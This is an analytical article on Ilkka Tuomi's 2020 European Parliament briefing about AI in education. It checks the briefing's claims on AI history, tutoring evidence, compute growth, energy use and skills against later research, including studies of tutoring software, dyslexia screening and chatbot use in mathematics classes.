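# Ilkka Tuomi's 2020 briefing for the European Parliament on artificial intelligence in education

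## What is the briefing, and how does it explain AI?

In May 2020 the European Parliament published *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in education*, a 12-page briefing by the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi. Tuomi explains what AI is and what led to its recent advances, surveys the AI products then available to schools and universities, and concludes that few had shown a clear effect on learning. He mainly proposes a European "clearing house", a public body that would collect and judge evidence on such products for teachers and policymakers. The briefing came out two and a half years before ChatGPT, when AI in education mostly meant purpose-built software such as mathematics tutors.

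### Origin, author and structure

The Parliament's Policy Department for Structural and Cohesion Policies, an in-house research service, commissioned the briefing for the Committee on Culture and Education (CULT). The committee was working on an own-initiative report, which doesn't respond to a legislative proposal and leads to a non-binding resolution. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, lists Sabine Verheyen as the rapporteur (the member who drafts the text) and 2020/2017(INI) as the file number. In the spring of 2020 the committee still planned to vote that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Opinion on education and artificial intelligence in preparation in the European Parliament*, so Tuomi was writing for members at an early stage of their work. The full Parliament adopted its resolution in 2021.

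The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* also cites another May 2020 briefing from the same department, on AI in the cultural and creative sectors. Tuomi could therefore keep to schools, universities and skills. A disclaimer on the last page of his briefing makes him solely responsible for its opinions.

Tuomi is the founder and chief scientist of Meaning Processing Ltd, a small research company. According to Inforte's profile, *Tuomi, Ilkka*, his earlier posts included the Nokia Research Center, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Seville institute of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. His best-known earlier work was on internet innovation, the subject of his book *Networks of Innovation* (2002), and on foresight, the study of how to reason about possible futures.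 He had also studied Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That background fits the distrust he shows throughout the briefing of forecasts that simply extend a recent trend.

The briefing opens with a page of key findings, followed by a short history of AI and a discussion of which skills people will need when AI is in wide use. Tuomi then classifies the AI systems made for education, weighs the evidence for them, and describes the companies that sell them. The briefing ends with a discussion of ethics and a bibliography. Its advice to Parliament appears in the key findings and at the end of the part on AI systems, not in a separate chapter of recommendations.

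### Three approaches and two types

Tuomi begins the history with a remark by Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General of UNESCO, that AI was the biggest innovation since the Palaeolithic. Tuomi replies dryly, "This may well be the case—if AI someday is invented." Tuomi means that AI is a research field whose many branches use different methods and advance at different rates, and that policymakers who treat it as a single invention will misjudge what it can do in a school.

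Tuomi then distinguishes three approaches in the history of AI. In the 1950s researchers worked on symbolic computation. Computers could manipulate symbols as well as numbers, and researchers hoped that programming the general logic of human reasoning would produce intelligence. It did not, because intelligent action also requires a great deal of knowledge about the particular subject. So towards the 1980s researchers turned to knowledge representation. They interviewed experts, wrote down what the experts knew as facts and rules, and built "expert systems" that reasoned over them. Tuomi also uses the field's nickname for this work, "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI.

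Artificial neural networks are the remaining approach. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and it learns when those strengths change. Tuomi describes this change as Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together, and attributes the current AI revolution largely to programmers' ability to use this rule in big networks. This is the wrong learning rule, because developers train modern networks by backpropagation. A program measures the error in the network's output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. A purely Hebbian rule uses no error signal. The mistake has little effect on the rest of the argument, which needs only the broader point that these systems get their abilities from examples.

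In the key findings, however, Tuomi lists two types of AI instead of three. The briefing doesn't explain the difference, but the three approaches are stages in the history of research, while the two types are those "in wide use today". The first type, which Tuomi calls representational or knowledge-based AI, combines symbolic computation and knowledge representation, since in both of them people write down what the machine works with. The second is data-driven AI, in which the system finds patterns in large amounts of data, mostly with neural networks. The distinction matters for education because the excitement of 2020 was about data-driven AI, while most of the AI products made for education over the previous decades were knowledge-based.

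### How a tutoring system works

The standard knowledge-based product is the intelligent tutoring system. Tuomi says it has three linked parts: a domain model of the knowledge to be learned, a model of what the student knows, and a pedagogic model that guides the student towards the goal.

For example, a pupil who has correctly added 1/5 and 3/5 might answer 2/5 when asked to add 1/2 and 1/3. The domain model contains the correct procedure (convert to sixths, then add 3/6 and 2/6 to get 5/6) and probably also common mistakes, such as adding the tops and the bottoms separately. The pupil's answer matches that mistake, so the program lowers its estimate of the pupil's grasp of common denominators in the student model, but keeps its estimate for adding fifths to fifths. A rule in the pedagogic model then selects the next task. It might ask the pupil to decide whether 2/5 is larger or smaller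 than 1/2, so that the pupil notices that the answer is smaller than one of the fractions added. After that comes 1/2 plus 1/4, where only one fraction needs converting.

A teacher can inspect every step here and explain in terms of fractions why the program chose the comparison task. But someone has to do the work of writing the rules and listing the mistakes for each topic, and the program won't recognise a mistake that nobody foresaw.

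The developer of a data-driven tutor would collect the answers of many thousands of pupils instead of writing any of this down, and would train a model to predict what comes next, such as which pupils who answer 2/5 will also fail next week's test, or which exercise tends to precede an improvement. Such a model can pick up mistakes that no expert has described. But it chooses exercises using correlations that the teacher may be unable to examine, and its choices are only as good as the records behind them. Tuomi goes further and writes that data-driven systems have difficulty understanding people who learn, because learning means becoming something one was not before. That seems too strong, because pupils' records contain plenty of learning, and a model can pick up how it usually proceeds. The objection holds better for an unusual pupil, whose path resembles few others in the data.

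### Why data-driven AI took off, and who gained

Tuomi gives three technical causes for the AI boom. First, social media, internet use and smartphones had produced enormous amounts of text, voice and images. Second, graphics processors, built for computer games, could also perform the simple calculations of neural networks cheaply and in large numbers. Third, the internet let companies divide the work of labelling data, such as marking which photographs contain a dog, among many people at low cost.

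AlexNet, the image-recognition network behind the breakthrough of 2012, needed little hardware by later standards. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images in five to six days using two gaming graphics cards, according to the calculations in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*.

Tuomi argues that the three causes together favoured the big internet platforms. The platforms had the data and could not run their services without processing it automatically. Their users also sorted and classified the data every day without pay, so it did not need to be labelled separately. A newcomer would have to buy what the platforms got for free. Tuomi thought this had already produced what "can perhaps now be called google-sized natural monopolies of the Internet". A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could.

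The phrase reappeared three years later as a forecast, this time in Finnish, in slides dated 21 September 2023 in the Finnish parliament's files. The slides, *Tekoälyasetus* ("The AI Act"), bear the names of Tuomi and Meaning Processing and cite the 2020 briefing for the phrase. But Tuomi describes a new mechanism there, criticising the European Parliament's demand that developers document the copyrighted material in their training data. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, had learned from roughly 300 billion words, mostly from the internet, and in Tuomi's view only the largest companies could negotiate licences on that scale.

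The 2020 account only partly fits the market since then. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers without owning a search engine or a social network. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reported in *Our latest work* that their spending on computing was growing three and four times a year. Free data from a platform's users was evidently not required to enter the market, though access to hardware was closer to a requirement. OpenAI still rented its computing power from cloud companies in 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the company's spending. Tuomi had also observed, in the part on skills, that breakthrough systems depended on data and computing platforms largely under commercial control, and this observation has held up better than his remark about monopolies.

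### The forecast that progress might stall

Tuomi's most testable claim is in the key findings: "The recent rapid developments in data-driven AI may not be sustainable." "Sustainable" here covers both a forecast that progress would run out of computing power and a concern about energy and climate. The two need separate tests. They are also in tension, since AI can become a large source of emissions only if developers find the computing power to keep advancing it.

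Tuomi based the forecast on the claim that the number of computations needed for a state-of-the-art model had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. The figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which is also the source of the AlexNet numbers. *AI and compute* found a 300,000-fold rise between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, so the measurements were more than two years old when Tuomi applied them to the present. OpenAI also interpreted the trend differently. It expected cost to limit the growth eventually but thought it could continue for several more years.

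Tuomi also relied on a remark by a Facebook vice-president that Google and Facebook were "quickly running out of compute power". The briefing misspells Jérôme Pesenti's name as Presenti and dates the remark to June 2019, but he spoke at a conference in July. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) shows that his claim was milder. Pesenti said that the two companies were reaching the most they could afford to spend on a single experiment. He expected their use of computing power to keep growing, but more slowly, because "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year".

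Pesenti was right about the rate of growth. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. That means it has doubled every 5.2 months and increased about 10,000 times in total. At the old pace, it would have increased more than a million times over the same period.

Neither he nor Tuomi foresaw how much companies would become willing to pay. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training. The first figure covers the equipment for one run and the second covers a year of spending, but that difference is not enough to explain so large a gap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the electrical power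 of OpenAI's computers rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and their computing capacity grew about 17-fold.

The models' abilities did not improve more slowly when growth in computing slowed. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, and since September 2024 the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year. The comparable rate for models without "reasoning", meaning training to work through a problem at length before answering, is 6 points a year. Over the six years since the briefing, the forecast has failed. Tuomi had hedged it with "may", and was right that nobody could extend the 3.4-month curve for long. But he also thought that AI might need new kinds of hardware, perhaps modelled on the brain, and the growth came instead from buying vastly more chips descended from the graphics processor. By 2023 Tuomi had noted the fast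 development of AI technology in a slide heading for the Finnish parliament.

Physical limits have since appeared, but not where Pesenti expected them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, finds that gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips are in short supply. It expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last at least until the end of 2027. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, these shortages make the most aggressive growth scenarios for the next few years less likely. Money is plentiful by comparison. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that amount to rise by another 75% in 2026.

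### The concern about energy

Tuomi called data-driven AI "probably the most wasteful computational approach invented in the human history" and warned that it could rapidly become an important source of global warming if developers kept adding brute-force computing. The evidence available in 2020 was thin. The bibliography includes a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019) gives the study's highest estimate for training one language model as the equivalent of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the lifetime emissions of five average cars. That amount is negligible on a world scale, so the warning depended entirely on growth. Tuomi also cites the energy used to mine a Bitcoin, but that is a different technology and not evidence about AI.

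Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030. Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, while the world's total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%. Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity, about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours that the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives for 2025, and that share includes computing unrelated to AI.

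Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that figure from the IEA's latest annual outlook. Gas could supply 60% of the power for data centres in the United States, and China is turning to coal for its own, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (2026). The IEA projects that data centres will emit around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of the world's electricity sector emissions. Whether that makes AI "an important source of global warming" depends on the comparison. It is a small part of one sector, but The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) reports a Harvard study's finding that the 400 largest American data centres already emitted more in a year than Denmark, before the AI boom had properly begun. Tuomi was right about the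 direction, but it was too early in 2020 to write "rapidly".

The charge that AI is wasteful is harder to support. The IEA estimates that the energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, and a simple text query now uses less electricity than a television running for the same time. But total consumption keeps rising because users have moved on to heavier work, such as generating video or having an AI agent carry out a long task, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Nobody knows whether efficiency gains will keep up with this heavier use in the 2030s. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 terawatt-hours by 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity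 demand.

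## What did the briefing find about AI systems used in education, and has the evidence changed?

By 2020 developers had built AI systems for almost every job in a school or university, but Tuomi judged that few developers had shown that their systems helped students learn more.

### Four kinds of system

Tuomi adapted his table of AI systems from a 2019 book by Wayne Holmes, Maya Bialik and Charles Fadel. The table has one category for teachers, one for the institution and two for students. "Student teaching" systems present set material and correct learners, while "student supporting" systems leave learners to build more of their understanding themselves.

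| Category | Examples from the briefing | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Student teaching | Intelligent tutoring systems; language apps that check pronunciation | Set exercises and correct the answers |
| Student supporting | Feedback on draft essays; chatbots that the student teaches | Help students test and improve their own work |
| Teacher supporting | Automatic test scoring; monitoring of student forums | Save marking time and point out students who may need help |
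| System supporting | Data mining for allocating resources; diagnosis of dyslexia | Inform decisions about whole schools or particular pupils |

Benedict du Boulay, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Classroom Assistant*, describes an example of learning by teaching, a program about river ecosystems in which students draw a map of the main concepts as if for another learner. A simulated learner then uses the map to take a test, and its mistakes show the students what they left out. Forum monitoring is simpler. According to the European Commission's *AI Data Examples* (2022), certain key words in a post trigger automatic feedback, and the teacher can see which students are taking part less than expected.

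The categories overlap; language apps, for example, appear under both student headings. The table doesn't show how many schools used each system or how well it worked, so it is best read as a list of what developers had tried.

### What researchers had studied

Tuomi took his overview of the research from a 2019 review by Zawacki-Richter, Marín and colleagues, *Systematic review of research on artificial intelligence applications in higher education*. They started with 2,656 records and kept 146 journal articles from 2007 to 2018. They counted 58 applications in profiling and prediction, 36 in assessment and evaluation, 29 in intelligent tutoring, and 27 in adaptive systems, which adjust material to the student. Tuomi copied these counts correctly and added his own percentages of 39%, 24%, 19% and 18%. These are shares of the 150 applications, which outnumber the articles because some articles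 covered more than one area.

More than half of the articles in the largest group, those on prediction, dealt with administrative matters such as admissions and dropout rather than with teaching. In one, a researcher used the records of 25,224 first-year students at an American university to predict who would leave. A neural network was right 81% of the time, against 74% for logistic regression, a much older statistical method. A university could use such a forecast to decide whom to help, but it would still need to find out whether the help worked.

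The tutoring articles come closer to answering that question. Most reported gains, some of them slight, but the studies usually lasted a single course or semester. Zawacki-Richter and colleagues also point out that the studies did not account for the novelty effect, in which students may do better for a while simply because a tool is new.

Tuomi emphasises that only nine of the 146 first authors came from education departments. That is correct, though four others held joint posts in education and another field, which brings the total to 13, or 9%. Sixty-one came from computer science departments. He also writes that almost four fifths of the articles used quantitative methods. The original figure is 73%, which gets close to four fifths only if it includes studies that mixed quantitative and qualitative methods.

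He then warns against reading too much into this. He argues that American journals tend to prefer quantitative results, so computer scientists there use their own classrooms as laboratories, while much European research appeared at conferences that the review did not cover. The warning is sound, since Zawacki-Richter and colleagues excluded conference papers, book chapters and unpublished reports, and 43 of the articles they reviewed came from the United States but only two from Germany. A bigger gap for a committee concerned with schools is that the review covered only higher education, and the briefing gives no comparable figures for younger pupils.

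### Was the evidence really scarce?

Tuomi concludes that there is "relatively scarce evidence about the benefits of AI-based systems in education". He makes an exception for tutoring systems in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and adds that putting a new tool into a classroom is not enough to improve learning. He attributes the lack of evidence to differences between classrooms, schools and countries. These differences make it harder to apply one school's results to another, but they don't prevent researchers from running trials.

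Tuomi cites du Boulay's *Escape from the Skinner Box* (2019) on the role of teachers. Du Boulay defends tutoring systems against critics who see them as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning through reward and repetition. He argues that the systems work well enough to assist in classrooms under a teacher's guidance, and that teachers can fit them into lessons in many ways. Tuomi goes further and writes that learning outcomes "do not depend on technology" but on how teachers use it.

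The figures du Boulay collected earlier count against so strong a claim. He combined several reviews covering 182 comparisons between AI tutors and ordinary classes. On average, pupils with AI tutors scored 0.47 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. In 18 comparisons with one-to-one human tutoring, they did slightly worse, by 0.19 standard deviations.

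Results also depended on whether the software checked a pupil's working or only the final answer. If a pupil solving 2(14 − x) = 23 + 3x types 14, a program that checks only the answer can offer little specific help, whereas one that checks every line can catch a mistake as soon as the pupil multiplies out the bracket. Compared with learning without a tutor, the answer-only programs raised scores by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and the step-by-step ones by 0.76. These averages come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate of how much checking each step helps.

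The average gain of 0.47 is probably too high for a typical school. The reviews overlapped, so some evaluations were counted more than once. One team of reviewers found smaller gains on standardised tests than on tests designed to match the software. Another team, which looked only at schools, found a gain of just 0.09, although its review included some answer-only programs. Nearly all of this research concerned mathematics, science and computing, where correct answers are easier to specify. "Scarce" was therefore a fair description of the evidence for most of the systems in Tuomi's table, but it understated the research on tutoring.

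### MATHia and its predecessor

The briefing calls MATHia, a mathematics program for American middle and high schools, "extensively tested". The large trials tested Cognitive Tutor, an earlier product from the same company. It was a whole course, with three weekly lessons of textbook and group work and two in the computer lab, so the trials cannot isolate the software's effect.

In the largest trial, researchers from RAND, an American research institute, recruited 147 schools in seven states. Half of them, chosen at random, used the Cognitive Tutor algebra course, and the rest kept their existing courses. In the first year the course made no significant difference. In the second, with a new group of pupils, high schools that used it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the Institute of Education Sciences,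 the government agency that paid for the trial, equates this to a move from the 50th to the 58th percentile. Middle schools gained about as much that year, but the researchers could not rule out chance.

Even the high-school result is fragile. Researchers who make several comparisons will sometimes find a "significant" difference by luck. The What Works Clearinghouse, an American public body that rates evidence on educational products, corrected for this in *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), and the gain was no longer significant. The clearinghouse looked at five algebra studies with 12,182 students in all. The average improvement was 4 percentile points, but the results ranged from a loss of 7 to a gain of 19, and the clearinghouse rated the effects as "mixed". It reviewed the RAND trial again in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), which accepts the trial's design without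 reservations and lists no significant effect in either year for grades 8 to 12. Carnegie Learning, which makes both products, still advertises the trial as proof that its approach "nearly doubled growth" in the second year.

The geometry course did worse in a study of 669 students at eight high schools in Baltimore County, who took either Cognitive Tutor Geometry or the usual course. Each teacher taught both versions, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so better teachers could not account for a difference between the groups. The Cognitive Tutor students finished 8 percentile points lower, according to the What Works Clearinghouse, although many students had dropped out of the study. In *Poor implementation of learner-centered practices* (2019), the researchers attributed the result to how the course was implemented in the classroom.

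That explanation fits Tuomi's emphasis on teachers, but computer logs from the algebra trial complicate it. The developers wanted pupils to master each topic before starting the next. Sales and Pane (2018) found that pupils often moved on without doing so and worked through units out of order. They did this considerably more in the second year, when the course had its larger effect, so the improvement can't be explained by pupils following the developers' plan more closely. Teachers may have learned when to override the program, though the logs alone don't establish that.

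### Lexplore and the eye-tracking study

The Swedish company Lexplore sells a reading test based on eye movements. Tuomi writes that its AI can detect "with high accuracy whether the child suffers from dyslexia", and attributes the accuracy to a large amount of data from the Kronoberg project, a long-running study of Swedish schoolchildren.

*Screening for Dyslexia Using Eye Tracking during Reading* (Nilsson Benfatto, Öqvist Seimyr and colleagues, 2016) used eye-movement recordings of 185 children from a project that had tested 2,165 second-graders in 1989. The project picked out those who scored in the bottom 5% on two word-reading tests and whose teachers also reported lasting problems, and matched most of them with classmates who read at an average level or better. The recordings, of 97 poor readers and 88 classmates, were made at age nine or ten while the children silently read ten short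 sentences. The researchers calculated 168 measurements from each recording, such as how long the eyes rested on one spot and how far they jumped back, and trained a program to tell the two groups apart. It classified 95.6% of children correctly when tested on recordings it had not learned from.

A school would get less impressive results. About half the children in the study were poor readers, but in an ordinary year group the share would be closer to 5%. Among 1,000 pupils, a test with the published error rates would flag about 48 of the 50 poor readers and about 41 of the other 950, so nearly half of the children it flagged would not be poor readers. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the study left out children who read somewhat below average, and they are the hardest to classify.

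The researchers also don't know how many of their poor readers had dyslexia, since Swedish schools rarely diagnosed it at the time. Their program learned to recognise serious early reading difficulty, which is a broader category. In a small follow-up, *Reading, decoding, and eye movements*, Gran Ekstrand, Nilsson Benfatto and Öqvist (2018) examined eight third-graders with suspicious eye movements and found signs that attention and verbal working memory might also be involved. Some later studies have also been small, such as those of 24 and 79 people included in the 2026 review *AI-enabled eye-movement and emerging multimodal frameworks for precision dyslexia screening*.

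A quick test could still be a valuable first step. The average age at diagnosis in Sweden was 13, by which time it is very hard for a child to catch up, and a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a closer look by a specialist. But Tuomi describes a promising screening method as if it could make a diagnosis.

### The evidence since ChatGPT

Tuomi noticed that students were already using translation programs and automatic subtitles for their schoolwork. But a general-purpose chatbot, which can explain a topic and mark or write an essay, does not fit anywhere in his table. Almost two thirds of people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI in 2025, according to Chounta's *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* (2026), a briefing for the same parliamentary committee.

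Chounta draws heavily on *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD found that students turned to AI mainly to save time and effort. About 31% of students who used AI had it produce complete answers, while only about 20% used it to plan their work or follow their progress. The OECD describes an "AI learning paradox", in which general-purpose tools improve the work students hand in while the students learn less.

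The main experiment behind that phrase comes from Hamsa Bastani and colleagues' 2024 paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in class, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some pupils had only their usual books and notes. Others could also use a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had the same model with instructions, written with help from teachers, to give hints and withhold the solution.

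During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127% higher. All the pupils then took a test without AI. The plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. Chounta cites the 48% gain and the 17% loss, and concludes from the wider research that purpose-built tools lead to more durable learning than general chatbots. The experiment supports that comparison, but not the stronger claim that a purpose-built tutor beats ordinary practice, because the tutor group's advantage had disappeared by the test. The experiment also covered only one subject at one school, and used a model that is now several generations old.

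A longer trial did find a benefit. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the consultancy Charles River Associates studied pupils who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools, over the two school years from 2024 to 2026. Pupils who used Khan Academy's online exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, finished 0.14 standard deviations ahead of the control group, roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 56th percentile. This account comes from Khan Academy, which notes that the control group was using other educational software. It also gives the usual range for mathematics practice software as 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. The new result is within that range, so there is no sign yet that adding a chatbot has made such software much more effective. The trial also tested the exercises and the chatbot together, so the chatbot may have contributed little to the gain.

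Companies don't have to run such trials. Chounta points out that they aren't required to show that an educational AI tool improves learning before schools adopt it.

Bastani's experiment and the Khan Academy trial both concerned mathematics, where Tuomi had already accepted that tutoring systems could help, so they do little to change his judgement that evidence was scarce in other subjects. They also support his warning that a new tool does not improve learning by itself. But his claim that outcomes don't depend on technology now looks wrong, because Bastani's two chatbots ran on the same model in the same school, and a different set of instructions was enough to prevent a learning loss. The most useful question for a teacher choosing software may be whether the program leaves the thinking to the student, which Tuomi's table doesn't cover.

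Tuomi also largely omits the possibility of harm when he discusses learning outcomes, even though the geometry trial had found a negative effect years before. The briefing does not warn that AI could shift mental activity from the learner to the system, although Chounta credits Tuomi with having given that warning in 2020. Its closest passage is about a different problem, the difficulty that data-driven systems have with people who learn.

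## What did the briefing take from Tuomi's 2018 report, and what did it change?

Much of the briefing's reasoning comes from Tuomi's longer report, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning, Teaching, and Education*. The Joint Research Centre edited and published the 47-page report in November 2018, eighteen months before the briefing. It contributed to the Digital Education Action Plan, the European Commission's programme for digital skills and better use of technology in schools. In the briefing for the CULT Committee, Tuomi kept an argument about which abilities people will need and another about the limits of systems trained on past data, but left out the theory of human action that had supported both.

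### Three levels of human action

The theory comes from cultural-historical activity theory, a school of psychology that grew out of Lev Vygotsky's work in the Soviet Union in the 1920s and 1930s. It divides what people do into three levels. The activity is why they do something, the act is what they do, and the operation is how they do it. In Tuomi's example, a teacher inserts a picture on a slide, which is an operation, as part of preparing material for a class, which is an act. The act belongs to the activity of educating children so that they become citizens, realise their potential and find good jobs. Nobody could work out that purpose from the slides, because it depends on what a society wants from its schools.

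AI affects each level differently. It can speed up an existing operation, such as finding the picture, or replace an act, such as writing all the slides. At the top level, it can change the reasons for doing something at all. Good machine translation, for example, might lead a school to reconsider why it teaches a foreign language.

Tuomi also used the levels to rank AI systems by ability. He placed expert systems on the level of acts, because they work with explicit concepts and problems, and neural networks on the level of operations, among habits and reflexes. He supported this by quoting a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. He concluded that meaningful activity was still beyond the AI of the time.

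That conclusion is hard to test. Tuomi believed that people can never put all of a culture's background knowledge into words, but also that learning at the top level requires language and dialogue. Language models have since been trained on an enormous written record of people's reasons for acting, and a chatbot can sensibly explain why schools teach history. A higher test score would not settle whether it understands the activity or only describes it, because that is partly a philosophical question.

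The briefing doesn't mention the model or replace it, so Tuomi's claim there that AI has trouble with human development depends entirely on the argument about past data.

### Do general abilities replace knowledge?

In 2018 Tuomi expected AI to reduce the need for knowledge of particular subjects, making general abilities relatively more important. He thought schools should give people a broad base for lifelong learning, and said this would be a partial return to the medieval liberal arts, which began with grammar, logic and rhetoric.

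The briefing develops this into an account of competence. EU frameworks define competence as expertise plus attitude, and expertise as knowledge, skill and experience. Tuomi calls the components of expertise "epistemic" (concerning knowledge). He widens "attitude" into "non-epistemic" components, which include creative problem-solving, emotional control, reflection on one's own learning, and the ability to draw on other people's knowledge. He then argues that skills depend on particular tools, as a blacksmith's depend on the anvil and forge, and lose their value when the tools change. Because digital technology changes tools quickly, he concludes, the epistemic components soon go out of date, and education has to shift its emphasis to the non-epistemic ones.

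Tuomi applied the argument to AI skills. He estimated that learning to use existing systems sensibly takes less than a week, and that a competent programmer needs some months to learn to modify them for a business. Developing new systems requires graduate-level theory, and perhaps 20,000 researchers worldwide could create new kinds of model. He doubted that formal courses in AI-specific skills would stay relevant, since new hardware might make much of this expertise obsolete. In *On the Futures of Technology in Education*, Tuomi, Cachia and Villar-Onrubia (2023) similarly questioned whether anyone could build deep expertise in prompt engineering (wording instructions for a chatbot), because the underlying models keep changing.

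The argument is convincing for skills tied to a tool, but much of what schools teach, such as fractions, doesn't go out of date when the tools change. Tuomi (2023), in *Beyond Mastery*, a commentary on the aims of AI in education, accepts part of this point when he describes mathematics as a system of concepts that normally changes only gradually.

A deeper objection is that problem-solving depends on subject knowledge. A pupil who wants to know whether a newspaper graph is misleading has to understand percentages and scales, and a general talent for criticism can't replace that understanding. The briefing's own history of AI supports the objection, since early attempts to program general reasoning failed for lack of subject knowledge. Two pages later, Tuomi argues that such knowledge is becoming less important for people. People, unlike the early programs, can look up what they don't know,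 but to do that well they need to know what to ask and when to distrust the answer. By 2023 Tuomi was calling building knowledge a precondition of learning, though not its final aim.

Tuomi had also become less confident that schools could teach the alternative, non-epistemic components. Many of these have roots in personality, he writes, and it is unclear how far anyone can teach them once children have started school. He suggests that AI might instead compensate when learners lack them. This substantially revises the briefing, which had treated education as already managing the shift towards such abilities.

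Generative AI has also weakened the economic case for general abilities. Earlier labour market studies assumed that AI would struggle with communication and social interaction, and Tuomi and colleagues regard those studies' estimates as obsolete. If chatbots can do general intellectual work too, general abilities offer less protection from automation than the briefing implied. The educational case for these abilities doesn't depend on jobs. Social Science Space's *AI Tutors Support 16 Percent of Learning* (2026) makes a version of that case to parents, arguing that an AI tutor can be useful but covers only a fraction of what a child needs to become a capable person.

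### Can a system trained on the past recognise change?

In 2018 Tuomi directed his argument about past data mainly at supervised learning, in which people label a large set of examples and the system adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Such systems, he wrote, "can only see the world as a repetition of the past". A program that learns to grade from old essays can award only the grades in its examples, and it will give high grades to whatever earlier examiners graded highly. Tuomi also considered this an ethical problem, because people are responsible for what they do because they can break with their past, and a system that judges them by the behaviour of similar people does not allow for that possibility. He discussed AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, separately from supervised learning.

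In the briefing, Tuomi drops the restriction and writes that data-driven systems in general are "inherently unable" to make sense of unprecedented acts. He concludes that such systems have difficulty with learners.

Three months later, England used past results to grade its A-level pupils. The government had cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, calculated grades with a formula. Teachers ranked their pupils in each subject. Except for small groups, Ofqual set the number of each grade mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the pupils had done in earlier exams, and then assigned the grades in rank order.

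Suppose a school has 20 physics pupils, and over those three years 10% of its candidates got a B, 40% a C, 30% a D and 20% an E. Leaving the adjustment aside, this year's group gets two Bs, eight Cs, six Ds and four Es. A girl who was mediocre at sixteen and has since become brilliant can be ranked first but still get only a B. The actual formula lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days.

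People at Ofqual chose the rules without using machine learning, and the ceiling resulted from their decision to keep grades stable from year to year. A program that marked the girl's own exam paper could have given her an A even if its developers had trained it only on old papers, as long as some of those had earned an A. The danger therefore depends less on the age of the training data than on what information the system has about the person it is assessing.

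The broad claim that data-driven AI can't deal with anything unprecedented has turned out to be false. AI systems have since proved mathematical theorems that had gone unproved for decades, so they had no earlier proof to repeat. Much of human mathematics advances by combining existing ideas in new ways, so these proofs count as evidence against the claim even if that is all they do. Tuomi had allowed in 2018 that machines might create knowledge this way. The proofs also count against Ng's one-second rule, and against placing neural networks on the level of operations, since Tuomi's model puts problem-solving on the level of acts.

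None of this shows that AI can predict what will become of a particular pupil. Mathematics has fixed rules and a computer can check the result, whereas a pupil's future depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as an illness or a change of teacher. At its reported accuracy, even the neural network that forecast dropout at an American university would misjudge about 4,800 of the 25,224 students. A newer model might do better, but its skill at proving theorems isn't evidence that it would. *On the Limits of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Education*, a paper from Monash University, adds that statistics can capture educational processes only in limited ways, and that schools lose something when they reorganise to be more "machine readable".

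Recognising a change that has already happened is easier than predicting one. Tuomi and colleagues point out that in-context learning lets a system adapt to information that was unavailable during training, so a chatbot can use what a pupil has just written. If a pupil who could not add fractions on Monday explains the method correctly on Friday, the chatbot can move on to harder exercises. The objection about learners is therefore weak against a tutor that responds to current work, but much stronger against forecasts that decide who gets a university place.

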